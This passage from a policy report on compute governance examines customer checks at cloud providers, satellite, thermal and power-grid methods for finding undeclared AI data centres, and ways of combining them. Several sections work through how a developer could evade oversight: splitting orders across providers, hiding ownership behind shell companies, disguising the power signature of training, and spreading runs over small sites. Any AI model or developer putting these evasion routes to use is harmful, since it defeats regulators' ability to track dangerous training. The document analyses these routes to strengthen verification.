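Banks have had similar duties for decades. The Federal Register's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) describes a 1992 law that let the Treasury require internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. Congress added a customer identification requirement in 2001. American banks must also report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000.

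Authorities recover very little illicit money through the checks. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized less than 1% of such money, probably around 0.2%. Europol later estimated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on it worldwide in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The UN's figures put seizures at about $3.2 billion (0.2% of $1.6 trillion), so compliance spending was roughly 85 times as large. The two figures are 13 years apart, and neither accounts for the criminals whom the checks deter or help convict. Even so, it would be hard to justify a cloud scheme that performed as badly.

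Customer checks would probably work better in cloud computing than they do against money laundering, because a cloud regulator has far fewer customers to examine. Banks search enormous numbers of payments, and a launderer can use small sums. A frontier developer needs thousands of chips for weeks and usually has to negotiate with a sales team to get them. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost about $86 million for 90 days. Spending $100,000 to investigate the customer would add about 0.1% to that cost.

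Cloud providers have less support than banks in checking customers, however. The Egmont Group connects 166 government financial intelligence units that share information about money laundering, but Egan and Heim found nothing comparable for cloud computing.

The early history of the banking rules also shows how hard such rules can be to enforce. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, but so did evasion. Some customers split large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

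### One order or five

A developer could do something similar with computing. Suppose a law requires a provider to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations. If a developer rents 20,000 H100s from one provider for 90 days, that provider can calculate from its own bills that the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and it must report the developer.

Now suppose the developer rents 4,000 H100s from each of five providers for the same 90 days. Each provider's estimate is about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is a quarter of the threshold and too low to trigger even Egan and Heim's first warning. All five can keep accurate records and obey the law without any provider or regulator learning the total.

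The developer would lose efficiency by training across the slow links between sites. It could avoid those links by training at one provider after another, but would then need a large cluster at each. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends recording the speed of the computing available to a customer as well as its total use. A check on speed would catch a series of large leases but could miss the five smaller ones, since 4,000 H100s is an ordinary order for a big cloud company.

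Regulators could find the five leases if every provider had to report customers above 10^25 operations to a single body, which would receive all five reports and could add them up. To avoid being reported, the developer would have to split the same work among at least 13 providers. A lower reporting level would make splitting harder but would cover more customers. The 10^25 level already covers anyone who rents about 1,600 H100s for 90 days.

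Pooling providers' reports works only if the reports identify the same customer. If five subsidiaries with different names sign the leases, the regulator will see five modest customers unless each provider has checked ownership and traced the common parent.

Providers could also exchange the information with each other, but American antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a law to protect such exchanges, and point out that the antitrust authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Someone would still have to add up each shared customer's use, which a government body could do more simply.

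### Hidden owners, other countries and private data centres

A determined customer can hide who owns it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites the diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei as an example of how Chinese companies can use shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around restrictions. TSMC had far more at stake than a small cloud company does, and far more staff to check its customers.

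American ownership rules have also become less helpful. Egan and Heim hoped that providers would benefit from a new rule requiring companies registered in the United States to tell the Treasury who owns them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed there. It is now reconsidering how often banks must collect ownership information for business accounts, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security has a rule that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a provider that traces a customer to a blacklisted parent may find that the blacklisting alone doesn't bar the sale.

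The best way to counter hidden ownership is to make customers prove who owns them. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer that can't explain its funding could lose access, and that officials could make spot checks, since so few companies buy computing on this scale. These measures would stop an obvious shell company but would be less effective against a front company with real offices, plausible directors and well-forged documents.

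Providers in countries that don't require KYC checks could attract the customers that others turn away. Egan and Heim warn that the United States could push business abroad by acting alone. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets banking standards and publishes a list of countries with dangerously weak controls. No such body exists for computing, but American export rules partly substitute for one wherever operators want American chips.

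Customer checks need not intrude much on privacy, because a provider can measure a customer's computing use from billing records it already keeps. Data protection law mainly covers people, and customers on this scale are companies, although their directors' passports and home addresses would need protection. Confidential computing doesn't interfere with these checks, because it hides the customer's data but the provider can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Companies have more reason to worry about commercial secrecy than about privacy, as they do with data centre registers.

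The cost to small firms depends on the threshold. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few large providers. The November rule applies from about 760 H100s, a number that a small cloud company might lease to its largest customer. At $2 per chip-hour, such a lease brings in about $3.3 million in 90 days, so a $100,000 investigation would cost 3% of that revenue. Governments could reduce the burden by letting providers reuse checks that a customer's bank has already made.

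KYC is least useful when a developer owns its data centres. Google, Meta and xAI train models on their own machines, so no outside provider checks who they are or totals their computing use. Egan and Heim suggest that the rules might also cover in-house computing, and *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a company shouldn't escape them by calling its use internal. Extending the rules this way would produce reports, but each company would be checking itself. Some outside providers may not be fully independent either, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

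A regulator that has chip sales records and a register of data centres can compare them with a developer's own reports. If the developer has built an undeclared site abroad with untracked chips, the only other company with a record of the work may be the site's electricity or gas supplier.

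## Finding undeclared data centres by power, heat and satellite images

A developer can keep a data centre off every register and fill it with untracked chips, but the chips still draw electricity and turn almost all of it into heat. Analysts can look for the power connection, the cooling equipment and the heat itself, sometimes without anyone's permission. They can now measure a known site fairly well, but finding an unknown site is harder, and telling whether its computers are training an AI model is harder still.

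### What a data centre shows from outside

A site that draws tens of megawatts needs a substation to lower the voltage of the incoming line. In the US, substations are easy to recognise from above as grey slabs covered in transformers and cables, but in China and the UAE they are often indoors. Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centres, expects nearly all of them to connect to the grid at some point, including those that start out running on their own generators.

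The load on that connection is distinctive too. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is about half their peak, whereas AI chips can run around the clock. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) found that only six of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have equally steady loads, so a steady load is a reason to visit a building but doesn't prove what is in it.

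Cooling equipment is the best clue in an ordinary satellite image. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where their fans are visible from above. A warehouse can have the same size and white roof, but it is surrounded by lorries and loading bays rather than cooling units. Data centres also tend to have rows of emergency diesel generators.

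Infrared images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that separates active cooling units and transformers from idle ones. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building, made after its reported start date of October 2025, which found the cooling units installed but cold. Both companies have a product to sell, and each describes a single site. But physics supports the method, because a building that uses 50 megawatts has to get rid of about 50 megawatts of heat. The method's main limit is that an AI cluster drawing the same power as the Rockdale mine would look much the same.

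Analysts have the most time to spot a data centre during construction, which takes about two years for a large site. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show cleared land and new buildings. An air quality permit usually lists the generators and their capacity, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name, although developers often apply through obscure holding companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Meta's Wildcat LLC. Governments differ in what they publish, so permits may be unavailable in the countries where an outside regulator most needs them.

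### Measuring a known site

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, since the equipment has to remove roughly as much heat as the computers produce. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and measures their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts those measurements into a cooling capacity. Then

computing power = number of units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead,

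total power = computing power × peak power usage effectiveness.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes a peak power usage effectiveness of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit (144,480 gallons a minute). If the overhead factor is 1.1, the building can support about 191 megawatts of computing and draws about 230 megawatts in total.

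That match is unusually good. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so those results probably overstate the model's accuracy. More cautiously, Epoch AI says its estimates of computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 megawatts, there is therefore a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside the range of 71 to 140.

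The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Other sources help to catch such mistakes. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard design because it has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

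Estimating a site's chips from its power adds more uncertainty. If the owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of computing power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative", even though Omaha is among the better-documented sites.

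The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two sites. Khazna, an Emirati data centre company, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

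At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the federation identified three substations, two types of cooling equipment and the gas turbines that had caused the permit dispute. One substation was about the same size as another with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which the local utility's figures supported. The cooling equipment implied a total of 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure is 300. This range is narrow enough to confirm the scale of the site, but too wide for a regulator to check the operator's declaration closely. Ten thousand undeclared H100s would need about 14 megawatts, which is well within the margin of error.

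### Finding an unknown site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company statements or other databases before it looks at images. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Analysts then searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

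By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* puts coverage at 15% in November 2025, so it has roughly tripled in a year. Most of the missing compute is probably unresearched rather than hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute.

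The Federation of American Scientists doubts that ordinary satellite images are suitable for finding data centres from scratch, because many buildings look too generic. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering the UAE's 84,000 square kilometres would cost about $1.3 million at that price. That is less of an obstacle for a government than for a researcher. Sharper images cost more, and clouds would often block the view in Malaysia. A person or software would then have to examine every industrial building in the country.

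*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that detection by power, heat and satellite images stops working for data centres smaller than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives the paper's reasons.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, rare on a small building | 335–1,325 |
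| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

A data centre with 10,000 chips fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. In a test, Joshua Clymer's image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better because they have sharper images and more analysts.

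All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide the site. If the operator is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also examine chip supply. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips with no known owner. Those chips are surely not all in one place, but there are too many to rule out a big hidden cluster.

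A government can photograph any country from orbit without its permission, but using aircraft or drones requires access to the country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. If a developer moved to an uncooperative state, the regulator would therefore lose the more precise methods and have to rely on satellites, which work best on large sites.

### Telling training from other work

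A fast power meter might show what a data centre's chips are doing, which a fan count or thermal image can't. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Chips that answer users' questions handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use varies irregularly.

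Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a changing frequency. In simulations, it recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs a reading at least twice a second, but American commercial smart meters typically record every 15 minutes or every hour, so a regulator would have to install its own meter.

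They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, disguised training needed 93–267% more computing to produce a model of the same quality, so a developer would need roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time. Either would make the project easier to find by other means.

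These are impressive results for such a cheap instrument, but all the power data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Even with the low daily false-alarm rate, inspectors who ran the test every day at 500 innocent sites could expect a false alarm about every two days. The meter also responds to any load with a similar cycle. Training a recommender system would probably look much like training a language model, but the November rule on remote access exempts recommender systems.

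The method needs a meter that the operator can't tamper with, on the power supply of a site the regulator already knows about, so it can't find an undeclared data centre. It would be most useful at a declared one whose operator says it only runs finished models.

### How large a site a big run needs

Suppose a developer wants to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.776 × 10^6 seconds), with its chips achieving 40% of their rated speed. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the developer needs

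10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 chips.

An H100's share of its server's power is about 1.3 kilowatts, and network and other computing equipment raises that to about 1.4. The cluster would need

32,500 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts,

before cooling. That is more than four times Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold, so analysts would have a good chance of finding the building if the developer didn't hide it.

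The number depends heavily on the assumptions. At the H100's 8-bit speed, which most frontier runs now use, according to Epoch AI, the same run takes half as many chips and about 23 megawatts. A developer willing to let the run take a year would need about a quarter of either figure.

Chips also keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows 1.6-fold a year. If this continues, the 45-megawatt run would need

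45 ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 11 megawatts

after three years, only just above the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The 8-bit version would need less than 6. The trend is an average, and individual products can fall short of it. By Parshall's figures, Nvidia's GB200, announced about two years after the H100 went on sale, uses roughly half as much power for the same computing, whereas the trend would predict about 40%. A slower trend would delay the problem by a year or so.

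### Whether to look for chips instead

Scher and Thiergart conclude from such figures that governments should put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. They are mainly concerned with a state that secretly breaks a treaty. Such a state could divide its chips into clusters of about 5,000 H100s, each using some 6 megawatts, about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 existing data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and any of these could house such a cluster without new construction for a satellite to see.

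Searching for buildings also turns up many irrelevant sites. When Scher and Thiergart were writing in 2024, AI accounted for less than 20% of data centres' electricity use. Inspectors who visited every large site would spend most of their time at sites with no AI chips, and some of those sites run classified government systems. The inspectors are looking for chips, and fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones.

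Scher and Thiergart accept that the largest runs will still need very large sites. Developers have used better chips to train bigger models instead of saving power. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^27 operations would take 455 megawatts today and still about 111 after three years of improvement. A government that mainly wants to know who is training the most capable models can expect the training to happen in buildings that are visible in satellite images.

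This reply is much weaker if the government is worried about a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can help design a weapon. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Together with the gain in computing per watt, that would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. After three years, 45 megawatts would become about 0.4, too little for any satellite search to pick out the site. Tracking chips would also become harder because the developer would need far fewer of them, but each would still have a serial number.

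Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where operators are less determined to hide, but they recommend both monitoring data centres and tracking chips for a treaty. Chip tracking would miss the chips that smugglers have already moved. Governments can find those only by looking for the places that house them, or by hearing from someone who works there.

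### Training across several sites

A developer could also split one training run across several sites. Each would be less conspicuous than a single large site because it would need a smaller substation, less cooling equipment and less power. An inspector who found one site might not realise that it was part of a larger training run.

Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres connected by very fast links. Training over slow links is harder, but newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before exchanging results with the others. Covenant-72B, released in 2026, has 72 billion parameters, about seven times as many as Prime Intellect's 2024 model, but is still small compared with a frontier model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that slow links waste a modest share of the computing with a few sites and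 most of it with very many. The paper recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, protection for whistleblowers, and registration rules based on memory as well as speed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that such methods may not keep up with the frontier, but warns that if they continue to scale, the physical visibility of large training runs "could erode within a decade". Although nobody has publicly shown the methods working at frontier scale, they have worked on bigger models each time, so a regulator planning a system to last ten years shouldn't assume that every important run will happen in one building.

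Parshall examines an extreme case in which a developer uses groups of only 16 H100s. Each group would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly 20 times as much as an average American household, so it would be obvious in a house. Utilities already look for smaller loads. To help find cannabis growers, Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20–40 kilowatts. The utility there compared readings from different points on the grid and cut the theft by more than 80%.

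A small cluster inside a factory or hospital that uses much more power and pays its bills would not stand out in this way, so Parshall turns to random inspections. The United States has about 235,000 sites that could mask a load of 26 kilowatts, and a run of 10^26 operations in two years would take about 130 of them. If inspectors chose *n* sites at random, each hidden group would escape with a probability of 1 − *n*/235,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

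(1 − *n* ÷ 235,000)^130 ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≈ 5,400.

That is about 2,700 visits a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. Splitting the run across more sites doesn't help the developer much, because each extra site is another chance of discovery. But for a smaller run of 10^25 operations, the developer would need only about 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make some 24,000 visits a year.

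Parshall assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors overlooked them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. The study also relies on trustworthy readings from the grid and leaves out sites that generate their own power. These assumptions are reasonable for the United States searching its own territory, but a host state that welcomed the developer might refuse to share readings or admit inspectors. The searches can also intrude on innocent people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued over the Sacramento lists.

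Spreading a training run across many sites makes the chips harder to see but also increases the number of people who know about them. Parshall expects each group of 16 chips to need about one hands-on repair a year, and someone has to do the wiring and provide the internet connection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. In the larger operations described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and the developer could not be sure that none of the technicians would talk.

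### Combining the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers.

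The technical layers would reveal the most about what a known cluster is doing, but several still need years of research, and sensors can be installed only at sites that have already been found. For undeclared sites, the human layers matter more, and they are closer to ready. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

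Money can weaken that loyalty. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A technician in Abu Dhabi or Johor would need a comparable reward and somewhere safe to go, since the host state might treat the report as a crime.

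Intelligence agencies can recruit staff, intercept messages and obtain records that no company would hand over, all without the host country's consent. But their findings are difficult to use openly, because publishing the evidence may expose its source, and other countries can't easily check a claim without seeing that evidence. An agency can partly avoid this problem by telling analysts where to point a commercial satellite. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan its inspections.

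Customs records, bank reports and energy data can also narrow the search. If chip imports surge in a region with no declared site to hold them, analysts can look there first. Satellite images may then show new cooling equipment, and infrared may show that it is running. Wasil and colleagues compare combining these methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, since one method can detect what another misses.

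A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose that four methods each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden site in a given year, and that their successes and failures are independent. All four miss it with a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

Nobody has measured the real rates, so the 40% is purely illustrative. The independence is doubtful as well. A site with its own gas supply, in a country that admits no inspectors and punishes informants, would be difficult for several methods at once. Suppose that a quarter of hidden sites are invisible to all four methods. For each method to keep its overall 40%, it must find 53% of the remaining sites (0.4 ÷ 0.75). Then

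0.75 × (1 − 0.467⁴) ≈ 71%.

Neither more methods with the same blind spot nor more years of searching could raise the chance of detection above 75%. A regulator would gain more from one method that works differently, such as an informant on the site, than from a fifth type of satellite image.

There are far fewer estimates of how long a covert project would stay hidden than lists of ways to find one. Parshall comes closest, but its two-year figure is a target for inspectors, not a forecast. The target is based on how long a training run can last before a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. This is about two years if a treaty slows AI progress, and about four and a half months at today's rates.

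A yearly chance of detection can therefore be falsely reassuring. If the 87% applied evenly through the year, the chance of finding the site would be only about 40% during a 90-day run, compared with about 98% over the two years it takes to build a large data centre. Most of the opportunity to find a site comes before anyone switches the chips on, and a developer can avoid much of that exposure by moving into an existing building.
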